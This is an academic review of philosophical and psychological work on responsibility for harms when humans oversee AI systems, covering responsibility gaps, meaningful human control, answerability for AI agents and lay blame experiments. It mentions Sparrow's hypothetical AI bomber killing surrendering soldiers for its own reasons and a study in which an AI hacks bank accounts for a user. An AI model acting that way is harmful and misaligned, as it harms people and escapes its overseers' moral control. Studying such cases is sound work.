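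Scanlon also denies that the value of choice explains blame. He thinks blame depends on the quality of a person's will, meaning roughly how they decided what to do, compared with how others could reasonably demand that they decide. Suppose you promise to collect a friend's child from school, but somebody knocks you out on the way. You are not to blame, because there was nothing wrong with how you decided, whether or not you had enough protection against the risk of blame. The two theories can also disagree about someone in Jones's position. He may be to blame because what he did reflected his will, even though nobody gave him a real choice. On Scanlon's account, an unused option therefore does more to justify a penalty than to justify blame.

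### The drunk driver

People sometimes lack a fair opportunity to avoid causing harm because of something they did earlier. Suppose a man drives to a bar, drinks all evening and kills a cyclist on the way home. By then he is too drunk to steer or to judge whether he should be driving. Pogge (2011) accepts that the drunker people are, the less responsible they are for what they decide. But while he was sober, the driver could have taken reasonable steps to prevent the death, such as not getting drunk. His responsibility for it is derivative, because it comes from a choice he made when he still had control.

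Lawyers call this principle *actio libera in causa*, Latin for an action that is free in its cause. Dimock (2013) writes that various Enlightenment philosophers first formulated it and that most Western legal systems accept it. Delictum's *La responsabilidad extraordinaria en sede de ausencia de acción* (2017), a Spanish teaching text, applies it to unconscious people. They normally have no criminal responsibility, because there is no human conduct to judge, but they do if they caused their own unconsciousness.

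The principle is less secure than its wide acceptance suggests. Dimock observes in *Please Drink Responsibly* that criminal law normally treats reduced mental capacity as reducing responsibility, as in the insanity defence. Drunk offenders are an exception that needs justification. In a summary of her work for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, she concludes that tracing their responsibility back to an earlier choice doesn't justify the exception.

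Tiffany (2025), in *Transferred Culpability and the Problem of Voluntary Intoxication*, argues that transferring culpability from an earlier choice to a later act violates the principle of contemporaneity, which requires the guilty mind and the guilty act to coincide. He criticizes a section of Canada's Criminal Code, but he thinks the same reasons count against tracing in moral philosophy. Drawing on the literature on moral luck, he would instead treat extreme intoxication as a matter of having caused harm. If two drivers get equally drunk and only one hits and kills a cyclist, then without a transfer of culpability they are equally culpable for getting drunk, and one of them has also caused a death. The same could be true of two nurses who mute their alerts on the same evening, if only one of them loses a patient as a result.

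Husak, in *Intoxicants and Culpability*, also rejects the appeal to the earlier choice but still thinks punishment can be justified. With a small caveat, he would consider only what drunk offenders were like when they committed the offence, including the attitudes their actions expressed. This approach works best for people who are drunk but still able to show contempt or indifference. It seems to offer little reason to blame someone who has passed out at the wheel, the case where appealing to the earlier choice looks most useful.

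### Switching on an automated system

Suppose a manager switches on the triage tool with the five-second lock, and after that nobody can correct its rankings in time. Like the drinker, the manager freely made a choice that removed later control. But the drinker damages their own capacities, while the manager leaves everyone's capacities intact and takes away the opportunity to use them.

Greenberg's *But What Does that Say About Me?* discusses a closer example from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. A driver fails to check his brakes and runs into the car in front. Even if he is alert and doing all he can to stop at the moment of the collision, he is responsible for it because it results from his earlier failure to check.

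By analogy, switching on a system can make someone responsible for a later harm if they were free not to switch it on and had a fair chance to find out how it might fail. The nurse often doesn't meet these conditions. Logging in at the start of a shift is barely a choice when the hospital requires it, and the nurse had no say over the lock, which a manager approved. In the five-second case, then, derivative responsibility is more likely to fall on someone who was not in the room, such as that manager, than on the overseer.

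The main objection to extending the principle in this way is that the later harm must have been foreseeable when the person made the earlier choice. The drunk driver's case easily meets this condition, because everyone knows that drunk drivers kill people, even though he couldn't have known which cyclist he would hit. It is harder to say how precisely the manager must have been able to foresee the death. If every detail had to be foreseeable, nobody would ever be derivatively responsible for anything, but if it were enough to know that software sometimes fails, anyone who switches on a computer would be responsible for whatever it does. The sensible standard lies in between, and Joel Feinberg's account of fault suggests that the harm should be of the kind that the choice made likely.

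If trials had shown that the tool underrates internal bleeding, a manager who switched it on without a safeguard could have foreseen deaths like this one. But suppose the tool worked well for a year, until a faulty update from the vendor made it misread blood pressure. The manager could have foreseen that failure only vaguely when switching the tool on, and so does not seem derivatively responsible for the death. The death then falls into a responsibility gap, unless the vendor or somebody else was at fault or people can be morally answerable for harm without fault.

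The objection is weaker once people learn about a problem. If a nurse reports that the tool has started to misplace patients and the manager leaves it running, the manager has made a new choice with better information, so it no longer matters much what the manager could have foreseen a year earlier.

A law could also impose a penalty without requiring foreseeability. Scanlon considers a law that punishes anyone who sells adulterated milk, however careful they were. The choice that exposes people to punishment is then going into the milk business. He thinks this makes the law harder to justify, because people are entitled to sell milk conscientiously, and the law lets them do so only if they give up their right not to be punished when the milk turns out to be impure. A rule that made hospitals pay for every harm their triage tools cause would need a similar defence. It would be easier to defend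 if it only required compensation, but having to pay would not make a hospital blameworthy.

### Blame without choice or control

Someone who forgets a close friend's birthday has not chosen to forget, but the friend may still feel hurt, because people usually remember what matters to them. Attributionists generalise from cases like this and hold that people are responsible for whatever reflects their judgements about what is important, including some omissions, emotions and beliefs they never chose. *Control, responsibility, and moral assessment* (Smith, 2006) defends this approach against the common view that responsibility requires choice or voluntary control.

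In *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, Levy contrasts attributionists with "volitionists", who tie responsibility to choice. He explains that for attributionists, a lack of control matters only because the action may not reflect the person's values. If someone shoves the nurse against the button and the queue changes, the change doesn't reflect the nurse's values.

On this view, the nurse who left the button unused deserves blame for judging that the man's falling blood pressure wasn't worth acting on. The nurse with the loose cable may have made the same judgement and deserve the same blame. A nurse who ignores a button still gives some evidence of how they judged the situation, whereas a callous nurse and a desperate nurse with no button would leave identical logs.

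The usual reply is that a person can have a bad attitude without being to blame for what it leads to. Brink and Nelkin adopt Gary Watson's distinction between attributability, which means that an act reflects the quality of the person's will, and accountability, which makes resentment and punishment appropriate. They describe someone who acts with malice but has no opportunity to do otherwise because of a serious mental illness. Hard feelings toward this person may be appropriate, but not resentment or indignation. Smith accepts that views like hers leave little room to distinguish bad agents from blameworthy ones, and she considers this an advantage of those views. Her position is easier to accept if blame is only a kind of criticism than if it also justifies penalties, which seem unfair to people who had no chance to avoid them.

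### The overseer whose mind wanders

Suppose the nurse has a working button and plenty of time to press it, and the screen shows the man's blood pressure falling. But seven uneventful hours into the shift, the nurse is thinking about a holiday and doesn't register the drop. The nurse didn't choose to ignore it, and may care about patients as much as anyone.

Hart thought that "I just didn't think" is usually a poor excuse, whether the harm is minor or serious. Greenberg explains that Hart held this view because people who fail to think about what they are doing usually could have done so. They have an excuse if their memory or other faculties were defective. Raz reaches a similar conclusion. He thinks we are responsible for both the successes and the failures of our powers to respond to reasons, provided that the task lies within our "domain of secure competence", the range of things we can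 do easily and reliably. If the driver forgot to check his brakes, he is responsible for that, unless something like dementia had made remembering extremely hard.

Noticing a low reading in the first ten minutes of a shift is well within a nurse's secure competence, but it is much less clear that noticing one after seven quiet hours is. Sterz and colleagues made a similar point about jobs so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. If they are right, the nurse may be excused under Hart's and Raz's theories, which would shift attention to whoever designed the job.

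Greenberg argues that failing to use a capacity need not reflect badly on the person who has it. A conscientious nurse's only lapse in twenty years may show nothing except that attention is imperfect. He concludes that blame requires both the capacity and a lapse that shows ill will or too little good will. This would distinguish a nurse who stopped watching because she found patients with stomach pain boring from one who stopped because a colleague had just collapsed. It would also mean that nobody is to blame for many ordinary lapses, which may be the right result. Some legal theorists go further and argue that negligence should never be a crime.

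Tracing responsibility to an earlier choice works only in some cases. A nurse who came to work drunk is in the same position as the driver, but a nurse who merely turned up for a dull shift is not at fault for doing so.

### Verdicts on the triage cases

The theories agree about most of the triage cases but disagree about the nurse whose mind wanders. Attributionists may also disagree with the others about the nurse who misuses the button. A nurse who took control and made a fatal mistake by misreading a label while hurrying to help may deserve less blame than the nurse who watched and did nothing. In the table, "yes" always counts against the nurse. The results for the first four theories hold if the nurse did nothing wrong earlier, and the last column gives an earlier choice that could change the result.

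| Case | Fair opportunity: to blame for the death? | Value of choice: no complaint about a penalty? | Forfeiture View: complaint given up? | Attributionism: to blame? | Derivative responsibility: to blame if the nurse earlier... |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No button | No | No | No | No | had the button removed |
| Five seconds | No | No | No | No | set the time limit |
| No warning | No | No | No | No | muted the alerts |
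| Wandering mind | Yes, but less after a long, dull shift | Yes, if conditions were good | No | Only if the lapse shows too little concern | got drunk before work |
| Unused button | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | (not needed) |
| Misused button | Yes | Yes | Only if the nurse knew the risk | Only if the mistake shows too little concern | (not needed) |

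## Philosophical accounts of responsibility for what AI systems do

If a manager and a vendor both took reasonable care and a faulty update still led to a man's death, his family may have nobody they can fairly blame. Since 2004, philosophers have argued about whether machines that learn will make such deaths common, and whether that would be a new moral problem or just a new kind of accident.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

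Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argues roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts, could decide freely and had suitable alternatives to choose from.
2. Manufacturers of ordinary machines pass control to operators by specifying how the machine will behave. Someone who burns their house down with a candle is therefore responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.
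3. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules by trial and error, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a given situation.
4. Often people can't supervise it either, because it has information they lack or works too fast for them.
5. Therefore, nobody has enough control over some of its actions to be responsible for them.

Premise 1 is the control condition, with the epistemic condition built in, and premises 3 and 4 give reasons for thinking nobody meets it. Matthias takes his notion of control from Fischer and Ravizza, but his wording requires that the agent could have done otherwise, and they don't think responsibility requires this. The argument probably works without that requirement, because a manufacturer who can't tell what a machine will do also seems to lack guidance control over it.

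One of his examples is an office tower's lift that learns from the building's traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer built a system that has to make mistakes to learn, and could not have predicted this one.

Matthias thinks it is sometimes acceptable for nobody to be responsible. Suppose a technician steers a Mars vehicle by radio, the signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the loss. He worries about learning machines because he thinks people will use more and more of them and cannot do without them.

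Matthias's argument is weakest where he infers a lack of control from unpredictability. He dismisses reliability statistics because knowing that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly is no guarantee against errors. But people need such statistics to decide whether to expose others to a risk. A hospital that knows its tool misplaces three patients in a hundred can't tell which three, but it can still decide whether three is too many. Matthias allows in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers, but he treats as a separate point what his critics make the basis of their argument.

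Premise 4 applies to the nurse with five seconds and the nurse with no warning, but not to the nurse who leaves a working button unused, so the argument does not excuse that nurse. Matthias considers having an expert check every result from a tool that diagnoses lung cancer, but rejects the idea because the tool is meant for places that have no expert. That reason does not apply to an emergency department, which has plenty of experts.

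### Sparrow's autonomous weapon

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft controlled by an AI system that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. There is no targeting error. The system has its reasons, such as the cost of guarding prisoners. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow considers who could stand trial here:

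- **The programmers.** They may have warned the military that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case whoever sends it into battle takes on that risk. And if the system really makes its own choices, blaming the programmers is like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
- **The commanding officer.** Officers who order artillery fire accept the risk that shells will land in the wrong place. But a shell doesn't choose its target. The more the weapon chooses for itself, the less fair it is to hold the officer responsible for its choices.
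- **The machine.** We can hold something responsible only if we can punish it, which requires that it can suffer in a way that could move us to sympathy. Sparrow doubts that machines ever will.

Sparrow argues that the programmers and the officer cannot be held responsible because they do not meet the control condition, and that the machine cannot be because it is unable to suffer. He adds that in war it must be possible to hold somebody responsible for each killing, because otherwise we treat the enemy like vermin. He concludes that it would be wrong to use autonomous weapons. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2016) shares his assumptions about just war but defends the weapons and denies that responsibility is the crucial moral question.

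Sparrow thinks that requiring a person to approve every attack would avoid the problem for a while. He expects armies to drop the requirement as combat gets faster and enemies attack the radio links. Even where it remains, a fighter pilot may see only icons that show what an AI system has classified as friend or foe. The pilot has the final say over the attack, but a pilot misled by a wrong icon has much the same excuse as the nurse who had no warning.

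Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, whose commanders don't control their choices and who are too young to be responsible for them. The comparison arguably helps his critics. If an officer arms children and sends them into a village, and they kill villagers, few of us would say that nobody is to blame. The officer chose to send fighters whom nobody could control, even if the officer didn't choose the victims.

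### Negligence, recklessness and accidents

A manager who switches on the triage tool despite knowing from trials that it misses internal bleeding is reckless, and one who never looks at the trial results is negligent. If the manager, the vendor and everyone else took reasonable care, the death is an accident, and we don't normally think something has gone morally wrong when nobody is to blame for an accident.

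Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer argue that our everyday ideas about responsibility already cover harm caused by machines. Peter Königs adds that anyone who believes in responsibility gaps still has to explain why they would be bad. Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a gap, because he thinks our practices of holding people responsible are flexible enough to extend to new technologies. In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue that either the harm is blameless or the appropriate blame is indirect and belongs to designers, engineers, software developers, manufacturers or regulators.

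A responsibility gap would then have to be a harm that calls for blame even though nobody deserves it. It is hard to see what could make blame appropriate in such a case. In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) call the concept incoherent.

Sparrow's bombing is the best candidate for a case where blaming people for recklessness is not enough. If the machine's decision was a real wrong, comparable to murder, then convicting the officer of recklessness holds nobody responsible for that wrong. But this requires a machine that makes decisions in a sense close to ours, and Sparrow doubts that such a machine would be a moral agent. Nobody thinks the triage tool committed a comparable wrong against the man with stomach pain. For ordinary AI systems, the reply that people can be blamed for negligence or recklessness seems largely right. But deciding whether the manager was negligent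 requires a standard of care, and John Danaher has pointed out that it is unclear what standard applies to software that learns.

Danaher also describes a different gap, which *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024) sets out in premises. When an agent causes harm, people want somebody to punish. If the agent is a machine and no human deserves punishment, that desire has no proper target, and people may find a scapegoat. This claim is about psychology, so it is compatible with what the critics say about desert. It also gives a reason to expect that people will blame whoever could have taken control.

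Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), think the critics dismiss the problem too quickly because they look only at blame. They distinguish a gap in culpability from gaps in moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Roughly, the last three arise, respectively, when nobody can explain to those affected what happened, when no official can explain it to citizens, and when nobody recognises beforehand that preventing the harm is their job. A hospital could have no culpability gap and still have the other three.

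When several people could be blamed for what a self-driving car does, Sven Nyholm suggests identifying those most responsible by asking who supervises the car, who can start, take over or stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to monitor it and who understands how it works. de Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, objects that each answer may point to a different person. For example, the passenger may choose the destination while the company's software chooses the route, and the passenger and the company may have little connection beyond the car. Identifying everyone involved does not settle how much blame each deserves, so having a stop button can be only one consideration among several.

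### Control gaps

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp think that the debate has focused on the wrong problem. In their view, people should build autonomous machines that pose only a morally acceptable risk, and a machine that fails this standard has a "control gap". In their later paper, they describe the gap as a mismatch between the causal control that an agent exercises and the moral control that it should have or imitate. They propose a second-order "duty of moral control" to address it.

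The triage tool with the five-second lock has a control gap from the day the hospital switches it on, even if no patient ever dies because of it. The hospital might close the gap by shortening the list of patients, lengthening the lock or replacing the tool, but not by blaming somebody for a death. Thinking in terms of control gaps therefore seems to be an improvement for anyone who designs or regulates such systems. It doesn't help the inquiry judge the nurse, except that a control gap is evidence of a failure by people who had more say over the system.

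### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where governments and campaigners adopted it before anyone had a detailed theory of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) developed such a theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They start by observing that being in the loop is not enough for meaningful control. A person may influence only the less important parts of a process, or may just press a button by reflex when a light comes on. Even a person with real influence may not understand what the system can do.

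Their theory extends guidance control, which Fischer and Ravizza defined for a single mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act. They then set two conditions on the combination of people and machine:

- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. If those reasons or facts were different, it would behave differently in a suitable way.
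- **Tracing.** It must be possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person, among those who design or operate it, who properly understands its capabilities and their own moral responsibility for its effects.

The tracking condition draws on Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if the person would not have held it if it were false. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It succeeded only because most of the wolves were standing in snow, and it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. A triage tool could go wrong in the same way if it learned that people who arrive on foot are rarely urgent cases. It would rank most patients correctly without tracking what the doctors care about, and it would put a bleeding man who walked in at the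 back of the queue.

They explain tracing with a pilot whose aircraft has an automatic system for avoiding collisions. Before taking off, the pilot should check that the system will allow them to do what they ought to do. A pilot who could have checked but didn't, and who then can't prevent a collision, may be responsible for it because of that earlier failure. But pilots rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If one of them let the pilot down, responsibility may trace back to that person instead. Designers also have a duty to make such checks possible.

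The drunk driver's responsibility traces back to his own earlier choice, but under the tracing condition, responsibility can also trace back to somebody else. That makes sense if the purpose is to find somebody who is responsible, but it can mislead anyone judging an overseer. One knowledgeable engineer may be enough to satisfy the condition, so a system can be under meaningful human control even when the person watching it has almost no control over it.

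### With and without a steering wheel

Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio applied the tracking condition to cars with an automated and a manual mode. They separate proximal reasons, which concern the next action, from distal reasons, such as plans and values, as explained in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026). A car may respond perfectly to reasons to brake, merge or give way to a pedestrian and still fail to follow the driver's plan to get home safely and not just quickly.

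Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, describe a car that can normally complete a whole trip by itself. Its driver must supervise it constantly and take over when an alarm sounds, but may let go of the wheel, and the car doesn't monitor whether they are paying attention. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues hold that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. If the alarm sounds two seconds before a crash, this driver has the authority to take over but little ability to intervene.

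A car could satisfy both conditions even if nobody inside it could steer. If a passenger recovering from surgery asked for a gentle ride, the car would take smoother roads and slow down early for bends. It would drive differently if she were late for a flight. Engineers who understood the car would have tested how it responds to such requests and accepted responsibility for it.

Tracking a person's reasons may not sound like control. A considerate taxi driver also responds to a passenger's reasons, but if the taxi hits someone, we don't blame the passenger just because the driver responded to her reasons. Herman Veluwenkamp raises the related worry that some moral reasons, such as the reason not to run over a child, apply to everybody. If a car responds to such a reason, we can't tell from this whose reason it is tracking, or who is responsible when it fails. Baum and colleagues answer that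 the relevant reasons belong to people because of their roles, in the way that a doctor has a duty of confidentiality. This helps when somebody has a well-defined role, but many passengers and some overseers don't.

The conditions that Sterz and colleagues set in 2024 are better suited than tracking and tracing to judging one overseer. The overseer must have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions, whereas arrangements elsewhere in the hospital can satisfy tracking and tracing. The condition of fitting intentions also covers a problem that the triage cases have not yet raised. A nurse who wants above all to empty the waiting room before the shift ends may be able to correct a bad ranking and still let it stand.

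A hospital could give a nurse a pseudo-option, such as an override that the software ignores, and then trace any error back to the nurse. Madeleine Clare Elish calls the nurse's position a moral crumple zone, because the person in it absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled.

### Taking responsibility, and having too many responsible people

When nobody is responsible for a harm, perhaps someone could take responsibility voluntarily. Some philosophers have proposed that a military commander should accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Maximilian Kiener rejects this but defends a more modest version. He thinks people can make themselves *answerable* for harm caused by an AI system just by saying so, much as they can give permission by consenting, and that they can do this even after the harm.

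The modest version is more plausible. The head of a department can say to a family, "I will answer for this," and from then on owe them an explanation, but a surgeon can't become guilty of a colleague's mistake by offering to be. It matters who makes the offer and how freely. If the nurse has to click "I accept responsibility for all rankings" before starting work, the click, like consent given under pressure, shows very little about what the nurse willingly accepted.

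In later work, Kiener argues that AI systems produce an abundance of responsible people, and that the practical difficulty is dealing with all of them. Baum and colleagues agree. They argue that holding a vendor more responsible does not make the hospital less responsible, so both can be fully answerable for the same death.

*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) presents a mathematical model of people and AI agents working together. It proves that, in this model, no scheme for assigning responsibility to individuals can meet four conditions at once when the agents are autonomous enough and people and agents influence each other in a loop. The conditions are that each person's responsibility rests on a causal contribution, that it stays within what that person could foresee, that somebody has more than a trivial share, and that the shares add up to the whole. Anyone who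 thinks that some harms are accidents will reject the last condition, and so will anyone who thinks responsibility doesn't come in shares. The theorem is still a problem for institutions that need shares, such as a court dividing up damages.

### Strict moral answerability

Baum and colleagues use Kiener's idea of answerability to work out what responsibility people have for the actions of AI agents. In their example, an agent manages email for the head of a research group, sorting messages, drafting replies and declining meetings dozens of times an hour. Approving each action herself would defeat the purpose of having the agent, but if she reviews only overall patterns, some harm will have happened before she notices.

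They propose that she exercise control in advance. She writes an agenda that covers what the agent should pursue, what it may and may not do, which considerations matter when the rules don't cover a case, and when it must hand a decision back to her. Later she reviews what it did and revises the agenda. Suppose that over a week the agent declines many meetings, each for a decent reason, and most of the people it turns away are students who need supervision. The pattern conflicts with her duty to her students, but she can see this only by looking at the whole week.

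On their account, writing and revising the agenda is how she fulfils an obligation that comes with her role. Following the legal philosopher R. A. Duff, they hold that what people must answer for afterwards depends on what they had to guard against beforehand. If the agent sends an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person, nobody has to prove that she controlled or foresaw that message. It is enough that protecting manuscripts was part of her role. What she then owes has these features:

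- **She owes reasons.** She must explain and justify how she set up and supervised the agent. She may be able to show that nothing was wrong, or that she has an excuse. She becomes open to blame only if she can do neither.
- **She owes them to particular people.** The neglected student and the author of the manuscript can demand an answer. They keep this right even if nobody can reconstruct why the agent did what it did.
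- **She owes them regardless of fault.** This is what makes the answerability strict, by analogy with offences for which the law requires no intention, recklessness or negligence.

David Shoemaker's work contains an objection to strictness. He argues that people can be answerable for an action only if they had access to the reasons against it, which requires an opportunity to respond to those reasons in the situation. If nobody could have foreseen that the manuscript would leak in this way, the head of the group had no such opportunity.

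Kiener accepts that answerability requires an opportunity to respond to reasons but distinguishes two kinds of opportunity. One is the chance to notice a reason and respond to it at the moment of acting. The other is the chance to take precautions beforehand against the type of harm that occurs. Taking precautions counts as responding to the reasons against the harm, because people take them for those reasons. The head of the group had a chance to guard against leaks in general, so she can be answerable for a leak that nobody foresaw.

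This seems to work, but it makes answerability less strict than the name suggests, because people can take precautions only against types of harm they could have thought of. Leaked manuscripts and deaths from a badly ordered queue are obvious types. But if the triage screen flickered at a frequency that gave a patient a seizure, and no one had known this could happen, the manager would have had no earlier opportunity to respond to that risk. It therefore still matters whether the type of harm was foreseeable, much as in Feinberg's account of fault.

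The death after the faulty update is a foreseeable type of harm. The manager's role includes protecting patients from bad rankings, and the manager could have tested updates, kept a backup or arranged spot checks. Even if the manager did all of this, the family can ask what precautions the hospital took and why it thought they were enough. If the update caused the death despite reasonable precautions, the vendor must also answer for it.

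The five-second nurse is in a different position, having had no say over the agenda. The nurse could perhaps have reported that five seconds was too short, and can be asked about that. Baum and colleagues infer that anyone with an obligation to guard against a harm also had an opportunity to take precautions against it. This is true of real obligations if "ought" implies "can", but hospitals can write duties into a job description without providing the means to carry them out. By this reasoning, people are answerable according to what they could do to make the system safe, and an override button that comes too late does not make them more answerable.

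Anyone who takes the responsibility gap to be a gap in blame will say that it remains, since the manager in the update case is answerable but blameless. Baum and colleagues claim only to close the gap in accountability, and they leave the question of compensation open. But Sparrow was troubled partly because grieving relatives are entitled to know who is responsible for a death and why it happened. Strict answerability gives them someone to ask, though it can't guarantee a satisfying reply, because there may be nobody who knows why the tool ranked the man so low.

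### Moral luck and the illusion of control

Baum and colleagues consider the objection that their account makes responsibility depend on luck, since an agenda written under uncertainty may not cover the cases that come up. They worry in particular that people will mistake bad luck for fault, moving from "her agenda happened not to cover this" to "her agenda was inadequate". They reply that she is answerable however the cases turn out, and that luck affects only whether she can offer a justification or an excuse, or is open to blame. They add that accepting some luck is part of having any role.

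The answer separates luck from fault in principle, but it understates the effect luck still has. If two managers test the same update with equal care and a patient dies in only one of their hospitals, both may be answerable for their precautions, but only one will face a grieving family and an inquiry. That is a heavy burden even for someone who is eventually cleared. It is fairer to expect a well-paid manager who chose the job to bear it than a nurse whom the hospital assigned to watch the screen. The people judging the manager will also know that a patient died, and whether they can assess the precautions without being swayed by the death is a question for psychologists.

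The other main objection is that agendas, inspection records and revision histories can create an illusion of control. A hospital could produce all the right documents without anyone reading them. Baum and colleagues reply that their requirements make the illusion easier to detect. A real agenda includes reasons as well as rules, a real inspection checks the system's behaviour over time against those reasons, and people remain answerable whether or not they completed the paperwork. They admit that the requirements don't rule out the illusion entirely.

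For the dead man's family, however, detection would require access to the records, the standing to demand an explanation and probably a lawyer. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that their account presupposes such conditions and can't supply them. An organisation might also misuse the idea of answerability without fault by naming the nurse as the person who answers for the tool. On their account this would be a mistake, because the nurse never set the agenda or had the power to revise it. But the family may not know that, and may not distinguish having to answer for a death from being to blame for it.

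## How people judge those who had an option and did not use it: experiments without AI

A family that blames the nurse who had five seconds to act may not realize how little time that was, or may be so upset that they overestimate the nurse's control. Psychologists used stories about restaurant meals, hijackings and stolen cars to study both errors long before anyone ran such experiments with AI.

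### Imagining a different choice

People often work out what caused an accident by thinking about how it could have gone differently. In *Mental simulation of causality*, Wells and Gavanski (1989) applied this idea to choices, proposing that a choice seems more causal if a different choice would have prevented the harm. In one of their stories, a boss considers two dishes and orders one for a woman, who dies of an allergic reaction to an ingredient in it. Participants saw the boss's decision as more of a cause of her death if the other dish did not contain the ingredient than if it did. In another story, a taxi driver refuses to take a couple who use wheelchairs, so they drive themselves and die at a collapsed bridge. Participants gave the refusal a larger causal role if the taxi had crossed the bridge safely than if it had also gone over the edge.

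In each pair of stories, the boss or driver makes the same choice and the same people die. In experiments that Gerstenberg describes in *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgment*, people's causal judgements also differed sharply between physical events that were identical except for what would otherwise have happened. If people judge overseers the same way, they should see the nurse's failure to press the button as less of a cause of the man's death when a loose cable had disconnected the button.

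But a person can cause a death without being at fault for it. The taxi driver behaved badly whether or not the taxi would have got across, and had no way of knowing about the bridge. In 1995 the psychologists Ahogni N'gbala and Nyla Branscombe reported experiments in which imagining a different course of events did not affect how participants assigned fault. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports a similar result for AI. Participants were told about a user who instructs an AI system to make money by hacking bank accounts, which it does. They thought removing the user would have changed the outcome about as much as removing the AI, yet they gave the user 86.7 out of 100 for blame and the AI 47.4. Imagined alternatives may help people decide whom to consider blaming, but something else must explain how much they blame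 each one.

### Lay verdicts on people without alternatives

Frankfurt's later work ties responsibility to "identification", roughly embracing an act and the motives behind it. Woolfolk, Doris and Darley (2005), in *Identification, situational constraint, and social cognition*, tested whether identification affects how students judge a killing. In the story they used, Bill has discovered that his wife is having an affair with his friend Frank. On the flight home, hijackers give Bill a pistol and order him to shoot Frank, and he does. In some versions, Bill had already decided to kill Frank and wants to do it. In others, he had decided to forgive the couple, and the order horrifies him.

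The researchers also varied how much choice Bill had. Under moderate constraint, there are three nervous hijackers and troops outside, so Bill could stall or fight back. Under high constraint, there are eight hijackers, four of them pointing machine guns at him, and they will kill him, Frank and ten other passengers if he refuses. Some philosophers objected that Bill could still refuse, so a second experiment added a version in which the hijackers inject him with a "compliance drug" and he watches his own hand fire the gun.

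The first experiment had 72 participants and the second had 48, and each person read one version. They rated how far they agreed that Bill was responsible for Frank's death, from 1 to 7. These are the mean ratings:

| Constraint | Bill wanted to kill Frank | Bill did not want to |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 5.49 | 4.38 |
| High | 4.81 | 3.11 |
| Drug | 3.25 | 2.25 |

A further 48 students gave a mean of 6.44 when Bill bought a gun and shot Frank with nobody forcing him.

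Bill's lack of choice and his reluctance both lowered the ratings. A willing Bill with machine guns pointed at him scored slightly higher than a reluctant Bill who had a chance to resist. The drug version is the best test of whether people require an alternative, but it has the least data, since 48 students were divided among six versions, about eight for each. Woolfolk and colleagues acknowledge that the 2.25 for the drugged and reluctant Bill may be partly due to participants who avoid the bottom of any scale. The willing Bill had also been planning a murder, so some participants may have been judging him for the plan. The drug lowered the ratings of both Bills, so the experiments don't show that people ignore manipulation. Murray and Lombrozo (2017) likewise found that people attribute less responsibility to someone whom another person has manipulated.

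The drug causes Bill's act, whereas in Frankfurt's own example Black never does anything. Miller and Feltz (2011), in *Frankfurt and the folk*, used stories closer to Frankfurt's. In one, Mr Green wants a security guard, Mr Jones, to steal Mrs Green's car at midnight. Jones doesn't know that a device in his brain will make him decide to steal it at exactly that moment unless he decides to on his own. He decides on his own, so the device has no effect. In two studies, participants held people in such positions morally responsible, blameworthy and at fault.

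In *Frankfurt-style cases User Manual*, Cova gave the car story to 200 people and analysed the answers of the 179 who accepted that Jones could not have avoided the theft. Of these, 163 (91%) held him morally responsible. When Cova asked them why, most wrote that Jones had made a choice or had acted on his own. Hardly anyone gave Frankfurt's own argument, that Jones would have done the same if Green had not existed.

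The tendency extends beyond English-speaking participants. *For Whom Does Determinism Undermine Moral Responsibility?*, a survey of 5,268 people in twenty countries, found that participants tended to hold a wrongdoer morally responsible even if he could not have done otherwise.

### Failures to act that nobody could have avoided

Bill and Jones both do something, while an overseer who lets a bad ranking stand does not. Turri, in *Compatibilism and Incompatibilism in Social Cognition*, tested three stories about failures to act. A manager doesn't give an excellent employee a good evaluation, a man doesn't warn people in a park about his violent dog, which bites someone, and a man doesn't rescue a child from a shallow pond. Some participants read that the person could have acted. Others read that the state of the person's brain made it "literally impossible". All of them rated blame from 1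 to 7:

| Story | Participants | Mean blame if acting was possible | Mean blame if it was impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 200 | 5.51 | 4.21 |
| Dog | 100 | 5.82 | 3.82 |
| Child in the pond | 100 | 6.02 | 3.24 |

Participants blamed the man considerably less when he was unable to act, but they still blamed him. Some may not have believed that acting was impossible, because a brain state is a less familiar obstacle than a locked door. But among those who put the chance of acting at 0%, blame was only slightly lower for the evaluation (4.11) and the dog (3.71), though it fell further for the child (2.60). The averages could also hide a split between people who blamed the man a great deal and people who did not blame him at all, and individual ratings did vary widely.

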